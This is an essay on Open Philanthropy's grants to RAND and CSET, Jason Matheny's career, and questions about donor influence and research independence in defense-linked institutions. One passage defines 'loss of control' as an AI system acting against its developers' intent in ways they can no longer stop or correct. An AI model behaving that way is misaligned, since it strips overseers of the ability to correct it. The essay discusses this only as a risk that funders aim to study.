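# Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and AI risk work inside defense research institutions

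## What are RAND and Open Philanthropy, and where does each get its money?

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research institution in Santa Monica, California, that works mostly for US federal agencies. From 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND tens of millions of dollars for research on artificial intelligence and security, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend most of it. RAND staff then helped draft parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which critics see as a private donor's route into federal policy. The choice of RAND also raises doubts about whether research on AI risk can stay independent at an institution funded largely by government security work.

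### RAND and its government sponsors

General Henry "Hap" Arnold created RAND (short for "research and development") in 1946 to preserve the United States' technological edge. Two years later it became an independent nonprofit corporation with the help of a Ford Foundation grant, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, a 2020 profile. The Air Force was its main client, and by the 1970s its researchers had also moved into education, welfare, criminal justice and health financing. Most of RAND's money still comes from government. The federal sources listed in RAND's *How We're Funded* add up to about 71 percent of its $469.7 million in revenue for fiscal year 2025. Defense, national security and homeland security sources alone provided a little over half of the total revenue, and gifts and foundation grants provided about 19 percent.

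RAND does much of its security work through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organizations run for government agencies under long-term agreements. *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, governs them. An FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research need that the agency cannot meet as well with its own staff or ordinary contractors. Its researchers get more access than a normal contract would give them to sensitive government data, suppliers' proprietary data, and the agency's employees and facilities. In exchange, the center must work objectively and independently, avoid organizational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to the agency, and not use what it learns to compete with private firms. Each agreement can last up to five years, and the agency may renew it after a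 review. The rule also encourages long relationships in which a center stays both independent and familiar with the sponsor's needs, though these aims can conflict.

RAND runs four of these centers and lists their history and clients in a January 2025 brochure, *Saving the Government Money*. Project AIR FORCE grew directly out of the original 1946 project and works for the Air Force and the Space Force. The Arroyo Center, founded in 1982 and at RAND since 1984, works for the Army. The National Defense Research Institute, which also dates from 1984, works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense (the Secretary of War on RAND's current pages), the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense agencies, including those for intelligence. The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center dates from 2016 and works for the Department of Homeland Security. According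 to RAND, all four produce only studies and analysis and do not build weapons or run laboratories.

### How a sponsored study works

The U.S. Army's *AR 5-21 RAND Arroyo Center* (2018), a management regulation, allows both Army offices and RAND's own managers to propose studies. RAND can begin exploring an idea on its own, and may spend up to a quarter of the center's annual budget on exploratory and supporting work. To become a full project, the idea needs a sponsor who is a general or a senior civilian executive. The sponsor and RAND's managers agree on a summary of the methods, expected benefits, staff time and milestones.

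The project then goes to a committee of senior Army leaders, chaired jointly by the Army's second-ranking civilian and second-ranking general. According to RAND's *About Arroyo*, the committee reviews the annual plan and approves individual projects. The Army funds the core program from its own budget line, and a commander who wants a study outside the plan can get one if their office pays for it (U.S. Army, 2014).

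The sponsor supplies data, including classified material, and reviews the work at the start, middle and end. When RAND asks to publish, the sponsor has 30 days to check the report for classified content and factual accuracy. The sponsor can refuse public release only if the report contains classified, proprietary or sensitive information, or factual errors that RAND has not corrected. It may not hold a report back because the report criticizes the Army or makes recommendations that differ from what Army leaders want.

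These rules come from only one of several clients, and they are weak evidence of how sponsors behave when a report embarrasses them. Some of RAND's work is also unpublished. RAND keeps a portal for Air Force personnel with draft reports and informal papers not cleared for public release, and some of the studies in its 2025 brochure have no public version. Still, the brochure includes cases in which a client followed unwelcome advice it had paid for. The military's Special Operations Command had already budgeted for an amphibious version of the MC-130J transport plane when researchers at the National Defense Research Institute compared the options for it. They concluded that the aircraft would not contribute enough to justify its cost, and the command canceled the project, saving $23 million over two years. RAND chose that example to advertise itself, so it is little help in judging how often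 clients take such advice.

In the seaplane case, RAND's researchers were free to answer "no", but the command had set the question. The Army's regulation similarly gives strong protection to a study's conclusions and much less to the choice of subject. The quarter of the budget set aside for exploratory work allows somewhat more freedom in choosing subjects, but that work must also fall within the center's mission for the Army.

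### What donors' money allows

RAND says on its funding page that it seeks philanthropic support because donors let it take up questions that are ["too big, too complex, or too new for our clients to address."] An Army general, for example, has more reason to pay for a study of spare parts than for one on whether some future AI system could escape its developers' control.

Philanthropic money does not always bring this freedom, because a foundation can commission a defined piece of work much as an agency does. The John A. Hartford Foundation, for instance, gave RAND $175,000 to develop measures for assessing the foundation's own priorities in the care of older people. RAND's president allocates discretionary gifts, however, so a study can start even if no outside office wants it.

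RAND's *About NSRD*, a page on its National Security Research Division, places work for philanthropic foundations outside the FFRDC, alongside work for the State Department and allied defense ministries. The FFRDC's special access to government data exists to serve the sponsoring agency, so donor-funded projects have no obvious right to it. Staff are less clearly separated, since the division draws its teams from across RAND. A researcher who learns on one project how Pentagon officials think can use that knowledge on the next, regardless of who funds it.

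RAND relies on its general safeguards for both kinds of money. Its *Research Integrity* lists staff training, screening projects for conflicts of interest, and disclosing who funded each published study. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, introduced in 1997 and last revised in 2022, guide reviewers at the start of a project, during it, and when the report is in draft. These procedures may well catch a slanted analysis, but they are less effective at the earlier step, when a donor chooses an institution whose head already shares the donor's concerns and then does not interfere.

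### Open Philanthropy and its donors

Tuna and Moskovitz started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Wikipedia's article *Coefficient Giving* traces their interest to *The Life You Can Save*, the philosopher Peter Singer's book on what people in rich countries owe the very poor. Good Ventures began working with GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and in 2014 the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project. According to GiveWell, it became an independent organization in June 2017.

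Singer's book is also one of the founding texts of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. Open Philanthropy developed within that movement and has funded a good part of it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the main recipients of the couple's giving, along with global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, follows the movement's approach when it chooses causes. It asks how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money others already give to it, and how much additional money would help (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Many effective altruists have concluded that catastrophic risk from AI scores high on all three, and Open Philanthropy has funded work on it since 2015.

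Open Philanthropy justifies spending private money on AI safety by arguing that frontier companies collect the rewards of more capable AI quickly, while much of the risk falls later and on other people, so competition leads them to spend too little on safety. It also concedes that the effects of this kind of giving are hard to measure. A program to reduce lead poisoning can test people's blood, but there is no comparable test for the chance of a rare catastrophe. In such cases, the organization says it relies more on qualitative comparison and intermediate goals. A large gift for a research institution's president to spend fits this approach because the funder is relying on the president's judgment.

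Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, but the money usually comes from someone else's account, so "Open Philanthropy gave" is shorthand. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director writes that for most of its history it worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". RAND's donor list for fiscal year 2025 shows the same arrangement, naming the National Philanthropic Trust under unrestricted gifts "as recommended by Coefficient Giving", Open Philanthropy's new name. The trust is a charity that holds money for donors and pays it out on their advice.

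Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, as part of an effort to advise more donors. It reports more than $4 billion in giving since 2014. In 2024, more than $100 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, and that amount had more than doubled by the time of the 2025 announcement. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, most of this outside money went to global health, so Moskovitz and Tuna probably still provided most of the money for AI grants in those years. The organization has also become less open. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it says it could not keep this up as it grew. Since the renaming, it has replaced its central grants database with a selection of featured grants for each fund, which makes grants like those to RAND harder for outsiders to trace.

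### What "catastrophic AI risk" covers

Coefficient Giving explained what it means by the term in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, well after the first gifts to RAND. The funder expects that AI systems could do catastrophic harm soon, perhaps within 15 years, and gives two examples. One is deliberate misuse, such as using an AI system to help design a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The other is loss of control, in which a system built to act on its own does things its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it.

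Two of the topics it would fund concern further dangers. One is the security of model weights, the numbers a developer sets in training that in effect are the model. A thief who copies them can run the system without the developer's safeguards. The other is cooperation among the leading states. A race for military advantage in AI could tempt governments to skip precautions, or to attack before a rival pulls ahead. Work without major relevance to catastrophe does not qualify, which would normally exclude, say, a study of bias in hiring software.

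Defense agencies have long experience with weapons, theft of secrets and rivalry between states. Loss of control over AI fits their habits less well, because it may not involve an enemy, and the danger may come from a domestic company or the agency's own system.

### Two kinds of independence

"Independence" has two meanings in the argument over these gifts, and people who use the word often have only one of them in mind.

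Donor funding raises the question of whether a research body such as RAND can choose its questions and publish its findings without regard to what its funders believe or own. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, raised a similar concern in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He wrote that AI specialists on loan to the government from outside organizations might be ["shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders"], and he named Moskovitz, who had been a major early investor in the AI company Anthropic. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, reports on the letters and adds that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who had come on loan from a think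 tank that Open Philanthropy funded, told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

The same article acknowledges that such ties do not show that a donor dictates anyone's views, since donors often back people who already agree with them. I expect that is usually the case.

 

Selection of this kind still gives a wealthy donor's preferences more weight in public debate, and rules about censorship don't address it. The call for proposals says that familiarity with the funder's outlook will probably help applicants, but also that the funder expects many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. For unrestricted money, the funder sets a higher bar and looks for plans that stay close to an organization's earlier successes.

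Independence from government is a property of a research field more than of any one organization. AI risk researchers are independent if they can treat the US government as one of the actors that might cause a disaster, and can reach conclusions that no agency would welcome. They can lose that independence even if no one suppresses their reports. Researchers who need clearances, data and a hearing from officials may come to share the officials' view of which problems are serious, such as the belief that the main danger is a rival state getting ahead.

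Discretionary gifts let RAND's staff study loss of control over AI without first finding a military sponsor. This makes RAND's research agenda less dependent on its government clients, but makes part of it dependent on one donor. The same money also brings AI risk researchers closer to those clients, who buy most of RAND's other work and are the people the researchers most hope to persuade.

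## Why did Open Philanthropy back security institutions, and how did Matheny move from CSET to RAND?

Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI and national security several years before it gave to RAND. In January 2019 it recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank with Matheny as its founding director. CSET would advise government on the security effects of new technologies, beginning with AI. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes the sum as large compared with the funder's other individual grants, partly because a new center needs a long commitment. By contrast, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, $116,744 for one researcher's projects on AI and security.

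Luke Muehlhauser investigated the CSET grant. He had joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and he still leads its grantmaking on AI governance, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*. He reviewed the grant page but did not write it. CSET's staff also had a chance to correct the page before publication, which makes its frankness about the risks more surprising.

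### Why a security think tank?

Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more demands for action on AI if research kept moving quickly. Budgets and regulations could then greatly change how much good or harm the technology did, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have well-informed advisers by the time those demands came.

Almost any think tank could have met that need, but Open Philanthropy chose one focused on security because of *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report and agreed with its main argument, that security officials tend to treat technological superiority as if it were safety. A lead over rivals does not prevent accidents or address what Danzig calls emergent effects,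 which arise from a whole system although no single part would produce them. His example is the First World War, which he sees as a result of how states adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy thought AI could produce such effects, including an arms race or a first strike by a state that feared losing its weapons if it waited. It also thought that pursuing superiority above all else could make these dangers much worse.

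Open Philanthropy therefore approached the national security community partly because it thought that community was making a mistake. The plan could work only if CSET's staff influenced officials' views more than officials influenced theirs.

The other reason was Matheny. Open Philanthropy concluded from several conversations with people in defense, intelligence and policy that they respected him, though they spoke on background, so outsiders cannot check who they were. It also believed that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. As evidence, it cited his years in global health and his part in founding New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat from cells.

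His founding team came mostly from government and universities. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology in the CIA's open-source branch, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. The center's goals included assessing technology in countries of interest to US policymakers, writing practical policy options, and preparing staff and students for important policy jobs.

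Open Philanthropy also saw risks in the grant. People understood advanced AI so poorly that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice about it. CSET might also do harm by drawing attention to AI and prompting regulation too early, although Open Philanthropy believed that the center shared its caution. (Four years later, RAND staff under Matheny helped draft federal reporting requirements for AI developers.) Finally, the case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for the center's plans if he left, which he did about two years later.

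### From biosecurity to the White House

Matheny came to AI by way of public health. In RAND's profile *"The Future Could Be Brilliant"* (2022), he recalls reading as a student that about 2.5 million people, most of them children, died each year of diseases that vaccines could prevent. He gave up his plan to become an architect. Some years later, while he was in India for an HIV prevention program, he learned that researchers had made the polio virus from scratch. Some of his colleagues had worked for decades to wipe out smallpox, and it now seemed likely that someone would eventually recreate that virus too.

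Matheny began reading about biotechnology and risk, and wrote to Andrew Marshall, who had urged caution about biotechnology. Marshall was a former RAND researcher who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He invited Matheny to a meeting in Washington, which introduced him to national security work. The *Jason Matheny Biography* held by Congress also lists posts at Oxford University, the Center for Biosecurity, Princeton and the Applied Physics Laboratory, without dates. In 2007 Matheny published a paper on how to reduce the risk of human extinction, according to The Cipher Brief's *Meet The ‘Apocaloptimist’ of National Security*.

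He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, to work on better ways to detect biological weapons. He later ran its Office of Anticipating Surprise, where he oversaw an experiment that combined the forecasts of tens of thousands of ordinary people. He was IARPA's director from 2015 to 2018, according to Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*.

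In 2018 Congress appointed Matheny to the new National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He kept that seat while running CSET, so he was advising Congress on AI while leading a think tank that relied mainly on one donor, though he had directed IARPA and joined the commission before that donor funded CSET. He discussed the commission's advice to Congress in Forbes' *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*. The commission wanted the government to appoint a senior national security official for AI and set up a working group with allies.

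Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021 and directed its work on technology and security until June 2022, with posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

CSET's income grew after he left. In January 2021, while he was still director, Open Philanthropy added $8 million for general support. In August, five months after his move, it recommended another $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Open Philanthropy also granted $3.33 million for a project on biological research that could also be used to cause harm.

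The four grants add up to $105.25 million. The Washington Examiner counts $97 million between 2019 and 2021, but it probably missed the $8 million grant from January, since the other three total about $97 million. CSET announced a $42 million increase in August 2021, apparently combining the last two grants, and put its total funding for 2019–2025 at more than $100 million.

Open Philanthropy did not explain in its short description of the August grant how it weighed Matheny's departure. His successor, Dewey Murdick, gave Georgetown's student newspaper a flattering explanation, saying that the original money was "basically a risk" and the new money was validation (The Hoya, *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). By then the center had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Open Philanthropy had evidently come to value CSET apart from its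 founder.

### Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House

Matheny brought Ben Buchanan with him into government. Buchanan taught at Georgetown, had been one of CSET's founding fellows, and directed its CyberAI project. Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for specialized jobs that are hard to fill. According to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, as lending institutions usually do, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. This meant that the public paid for his work rather than CSET's donors.

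The newspaper's case for a conflict of interest starts with the timing of Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. He took part in the company's first funding round, of $124 million, in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep such restrictions. In his 2024 letters, Senator Cruz had more broadly accused large AI companies of influencing the Biden administration's policy from the inside to weaken competition.

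Buchanan denied any conflict and said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He also said that Congress passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government, and that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used it to hire AI experts. This shows that the arrangement was lawful and ordinary, but it could still have involved a conflict.

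The evidence that Anthropic's interests shaped the chip policy is weak. The Examiner's article describes no contact about chips between Buchanan and either Moskovitz or the company, and Anthropic's letter came years after Buchanan joined the White House. Open Philanthropy's interest in the subject also seems to predate the investment. Muehlhauser's 2020 essay *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* lists studies of semiconductor supply chains among the work he had found helpful.

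Buchanan's project also depended less on Moskovitz's money than CSET as a whole did. According to CSET, the project began in January 2020 with support from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The foundation's *Georgetown University* records a two-year, $2 million grant for it.

However, a donor can create a conflict of interest without giving instructions. Buchanan was on leave from a university where his research center relied mainly on one funder, and he could reasonably expect to go back. Reimbursing his salary did not change that. Matheny had also chosen a colleague from the center he had just left, where Open Philanthropy's money had helped bring the two together. Buchanan was a plausible candidate anyway, so it is hard to say how far the donor's influence extended.

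### RAND chooses a president

On June 7, 2022, RAND (2022) announced that its board of trustees had appointed Matheny as RAND's sixth president and chief executive. He would start on July 5, succeeding Michael Rich, who had led RAND since 2011. The board's chair, Michael Leiter, said that a search committee had reviewed nearly 200 potential leaders and had asked staff, clients, "grantmakers, donors and other stakeholders" what kind of leadership RAND needed.

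He did not name the grantmakers or donors. Open Philanthropy could have been among them, but neither the announcement nor RAND's profile of Matheny two months later mentions it. The Washington Examiner, which was looking for links between the funder and federal policy, does not allege that Open Philanthropy had a part in the appointment. Richard Danzig is a personal tie between RAND's board and the reasoning behind the CSET grant. ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* introduces him as a member of RAND's board, but that does not establish that he was on it in 2022, or that he favored Matheny if he was.

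None of this shows that Open Philanthropy helped choose RAND's president. The trustees had good reasons of their own to want Matheny, a former director of IARPA who had just worked in the White House. Open Philanthropy did add to his record by funding CSET, which he founded. Its later gifts to RAND, which were for Matheny to allocate, suggest that it already trusted him.

RAND's profile lists Matheny's priorities as strengthening the competitiveness of democracies, preventing technological disaster, and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's term for the shrinking role of facts and analysis in public life. As an example of technological risk, he said a new virus could be made from scratch for $100,000, while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion to develop, giving the attacker a 10,000-to-one cost advantage. He also wanted RAND to understand China as well as it had once understood the Soviet Union,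 and he spoke of poverty, climate change and aging. Little in the profile suggested a large AI program, although he had just spent years on the subject.

At the end of the profile he says he hopes people will remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". He was probably half joking. A reduction of that size would save, on average, less than one of the roughly eight billion people now alive. It would be a serious ambition only for someone who also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent, as many effective altruists do.

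A year into his job at RAND, Matheny told Jordan Schneider in *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* (2023) that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money in absolute terms as CSET or the early RAND had. It was a smaller share of the budget, however. He credited foundations, which he did not name, and ambitious projects for clients such as the Office of Net Assessment.

### The case for working inside institutions

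Muehlhauser started with the problem that nobody knew which policies to support. In his 2020 essay, he explains that stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk or give an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less of a contest over fixed resources or leave too little time to develop safeguards. He calls this "sign uncertainty" because the funder does not know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

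A risk of harm can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of achieving almost nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units. If half of that 40 percent is instead a chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.2 × 100) − (0.2 × 100), or zero, even though the grant is just as likely to have a large effect.

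A funder in this position can still pay for research, and for capable people who will be available once the right policy is clearer. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2025) gives this as the reason Open Philanthropy focused on research, institutions and training experts in its early years, and left recipients free to disagree with it. But a donor that funds a center with many China analysts and former defense officials has still taken a side to some degree, because such a center is likely to favor some policies over others.

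Neither Matheny nor Muehlhauser has set out a single argument for placing AI risk work in established institutions, but their statements support one with four premises:

1. Officials are more likely to trust a body they already know.
2. Clearances and government contracts give its researchers access to decisions.
3. The expertise has to exist before a crisis.
4. Some of the people it trains will move into government and take that expertise with them.

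Matheny told Schneider that RAND had kept its credibility with both political parties fairly well for 75 years. He said most of its questions came from civil servants who stayed in their jobs when administrations changed. He was describing his own institution, and he did not claim that research on AI risk becomes more persuasive when RAND publishes it.

CSET doesn't fit this premise well, since it had no reputation of its own in 2019. It could rely on the reputations of Georgetown and of founders with long government careers, and within three years the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI had all cited it. The commission's citation is weak evidence of outside trust, since Matheny was a member. Still, the center's quick rise suggests that officials trust people with the right background at least as much as they trust old institutions.

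RAND's contracts were harder to reproduce. Matheny told Schneider that RAND probably runs more classified war games than any other think tank. In these exercises, officials work through a crisis and test strategies to see where they fail. Marshall had once told Matheny that war games were RAND's most important contribution to method, because they made decision makers notice that their assumptions were unrealistic. The games are therefore an excellent place for an analyst who doubts that a military lead in AI brings safety to make that case to officials.

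The contracts also give RAND a chance to change a client's question. Matheny said that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results, but that RAND persuades the sponsor to accept a better framing perhaps a third of the time. If that estimate is right, sponsors have less control over the subject than the Army's formal rules suggest. But he gave no count to support the estimate and no example about AI.

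He did describe how donor-funded researchers might meet officials. RAND was advertising technology and security policy fellowships that let fellows choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time. They would spend the rest on analysis for policymakers, and might work with an assistant secretary of defense. This contact matters more for donor-funded projects because they have no automatic right to the federal centers' data.

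In his essay, Muehlhauser uses the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 to illustrate the value of having experts ready. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on the danger that Soviet weapons could escape control, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the law under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

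Muehlhauser uses the story only to show that good governance of a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and he warns against reading it as a claim that AI's dangers resemble those of nuclear weapons. He doesn't draw the lesson about preparing early himself, but it is a fair inference, because Carter's group could not have learned the subject from scratch in the months available. The foundations' influence is less clear, because according to a note in the essay, the senators and their staffs were already working on a similar plan when Carter briefed them. A funder cannot count on its experts finding people so ready to act. Foundation-funded experts also helped write federal policy in this case, which is what critics object to in RAND's work on the executive order.

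CSET's stated founding goals included preparing people for policy jobs, and in 2020 Muehlhauser named the center as an example of Open Philanthropy's support for training and advice to governments and companies. By August 2021, former CSET staff worked at the National Security Council, at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and in Congress. Matheny likes the saying "personnel is policy", and he used it with Schneider to talk about whom RAND should hire and promote. He did not mention placing allies in government.

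Cruz and other critics infer from such moves that the funder's people serve its interests once in office. The statements and grant pages support the narrower claim that Open Philanthropy wanted officials who understood catastrophic risks from AI and paid institutions that would train them.

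## How much did Open Philanthropy give RAND, and on what terms?

Open Philanthropy made its first AI-related gift to RAND in April 2023, nine months after Matheny became president. By September 2025 it had made seven awards totaling $42 million. Six of them, worth $32 million, were gifts for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The seventh was a $10 million grant for Canary, a project in which RAND and the nonprofit METR develop tests for dangerous capabilities in AI systems.

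| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund on emerging technology and security | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; Pardee RAND Graduate School; new center for China studies | Luke Muehlhauser |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
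| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives in emerging technology | Not established |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund; Pardee RAND Graduate School; new center for China studies | Luke Muehlhauser |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary | Not established |

Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, recommended at least half of this, or $21 million. Levin worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, Matheny put the entire gift that Levin recommended into TASP, where RAND first housed its donor-funded AI work.

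Open Philanthropy published very little of its reasoning. When it announced the first gift, it wrote that it was impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and that RAND was well placed to use the money. It listed no risks or reservations, although it had listed several for CSET. Its description of the April 2024 gift repeats these sentences, including a mistake in CSET's name, so staff probably copied the text.

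They may have done the same in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, on the October 2023 gift, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* list the same four uses, and the second still describes the China center as "new" nineteen months later. Neither gives the amount for each use. Open Philanthropy counts all six gifts under its work on risks from advanced AI, but the graduate school and the China center need not involve AI, so RAND probably spent less than the full sum on AI research.

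The Canary grant is harder to trace. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a group of donors hosted by the conference organization TED, raised about $38 million for Canary. About $17 million was for METR, and the remaining $21 million or so was presumably for RAND. METR names several of the project's donors, including the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, but not Open Philanthropy. RAND's *Canary* does not mention Open Philanthropy either. It credits the Audacious Project and RAND's own "discretionary research funds", which may include money from Open Philanthropy's earlier gifts. The $10 million could be part of the Audacious money or an addition to it. The $32 million in gifts is more certain, because Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures has described each gift publicly.

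Any award since September 2025 would be hard for outsiders to find, because RAND's current list of funders stops at that month and Coefficient Giving now publishes only a selection of its grants.

Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity, outside its AI program. Matheny could again decide how to allocate the money, and he assigned it to research on preventing and preparing for pandemics and to training people for the field. According to Open Philanthropy, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led its biosecurity work, recommended the grant. This brings the total since 2023 to $56 million, of which Matheny could allocate $46 million. In 2014, long before Matheny arrived, Good Ventures paid RAND $103,000 for a report on marijuana policy.

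### What the president's discretion means

A government contract sets the subject of a study before work begins. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, its contracts specify the work, the timetable and the date the client will get the final report. RAND treats the finished study as its only obligation to the client and records revenue as it does the work.

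The Gates Foundation's *RAND Corporation* (2026) records a similarly specific grant of $599,732 for a 22-month national survey of school counselors. RAND will ask counselors which math courses their schools offer and how students end up in traditional advanced courses or newer ones such as data science. RAND could not decide partway through to spend the money on AI research instead.

The marijuana report worked in a similar way. A 2014 Vermont law required a state official to report on the consequences of legalization but provided no money. The official found $20,000 for it. Beau Kilmer, co-director of RAND's drug policy center, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and Good Ventures paid the difference. RAND had asked for the grant, so it had some say in the topic, but the law prescribed part of the contents and set a deadline of January 15, 2015.

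Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* gives the reasons for that small grant and its possible faults, such as that RAND's rates seemed fairly high and that Vermont might never change its law. The write-up is longer than the descriptions of the six AI gifts combined, though those gifts were worth about 300 times as much. This is partly because a funder has less to write about when it hasn't chosen a project. But as a result, outsiders know more about why Open Philanthropy paid for one marijuana report than about why it gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023.

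Open Philanthropy let Matheny choose the subjects its AI gifts would fund. By the time it described each gift, he had already assigned the money to broad uses. Open Philanthropy does not say whether he had discussed those uses with its staff beforehand. He probably had, given how well they knew each other's views, but a donor can learn a grantee's plans without dictating them.

Open Philanthropy often lets recipients decide how to spend its money. The listing that announced the July 2024 gift, for example, also includes $3 million over two years in general support for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group. The RAND gifts, however, leave the choice to a named person, Matheny. General support for RAND, which has a budget of about half a billion dollars, could go to almost any department, from health care to education. By giving the choice to Matheny, Open Philanthropy could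 expect the money to go to subjects they both cared about without writing that into the terms.

The arrangements also differ in who can take the money back. Federal agencies can end a contract or refuse to cover costs that break their rules. One Pentagon agency audits RAND's contract costs, and another decides whether to accept them. RAND reports no significant refusals so far.

Foundations can attach conditions to a grant, such as a performance target or limits on how RAND uses the funds. Until RAND meets the conditions, the foundation has the right to recover what it has paid or withdraw its promise. At the end of September 2025, RAND had about $20.4 million in conditional private grants that it had not yet counted as revenue, most of it for specific research. RAND counts an unconditional gift in full when the donor promises it, even if some of the cash will arrive in later years.

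Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND look unconditional. The short descriptions on its website mention no milestones and no right to recover the money, and RAND lists gifts made on Coefficient Giving's advice in fiscal 2025 under "Unrestricted Gifts". This is good evidence but not proof, since the descriptions may leave out terms in the gift agreement.

Open Philanthropy could still decide not to give again. It made the six gifts over 25 months, and none of the descriptions includes a commitment to fund RAND for a set number of years. CSET, by contrast, had started with five years of funding. If RAND used the gifts to hire people, it had a reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought of their work, even if Open Philanthropy could not take the money back.

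A contract client receives the study it paid for, and federal auditors can inspect the costs. The Vermont grant produced a public report by a fixed date. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its discretionary gifts don't specify a product RAND must deliver. RAND's annual list names donors who gave at least $100,000, but doesn't show how much each gave or which studies the gifts supported. On its Canary page, for example, RAND discloses that discretionary funds supported related research but doesn't identify the donors.

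### The awards compared with RAND's budget

RAND's fiscal year runs from October to September, so the October 2023 gift falls in fiscal 2024. The table compares the awards dated in each fiscal year with the revenue in RAND's audited accounts. RAND records gifts, including unconditional promises, under "Contributions".

| Fiscal year | Open Philanthropy's AI awards | RAND's total revenue | Awards as share of revenue | RAND's contributions | Awards compared with contributions |
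|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $510.7 million | 5% | $32.7 million | 73% |
| 2025 | $12.5 million | $555.7 million | 2% | $96.7 million | 13% |

These figures give a sense of scale, but Open Philanthropy may not have supplied 73 percent of RAND's contributions in fiscal 2024. RAND may count an award in a different year from the one in which it was made. It also records foundation grants for research on a separate line, "contracts and grants", and the Canary grant may belong there. Without Canary, the 2025 awards come to about 3 percent of contributions.

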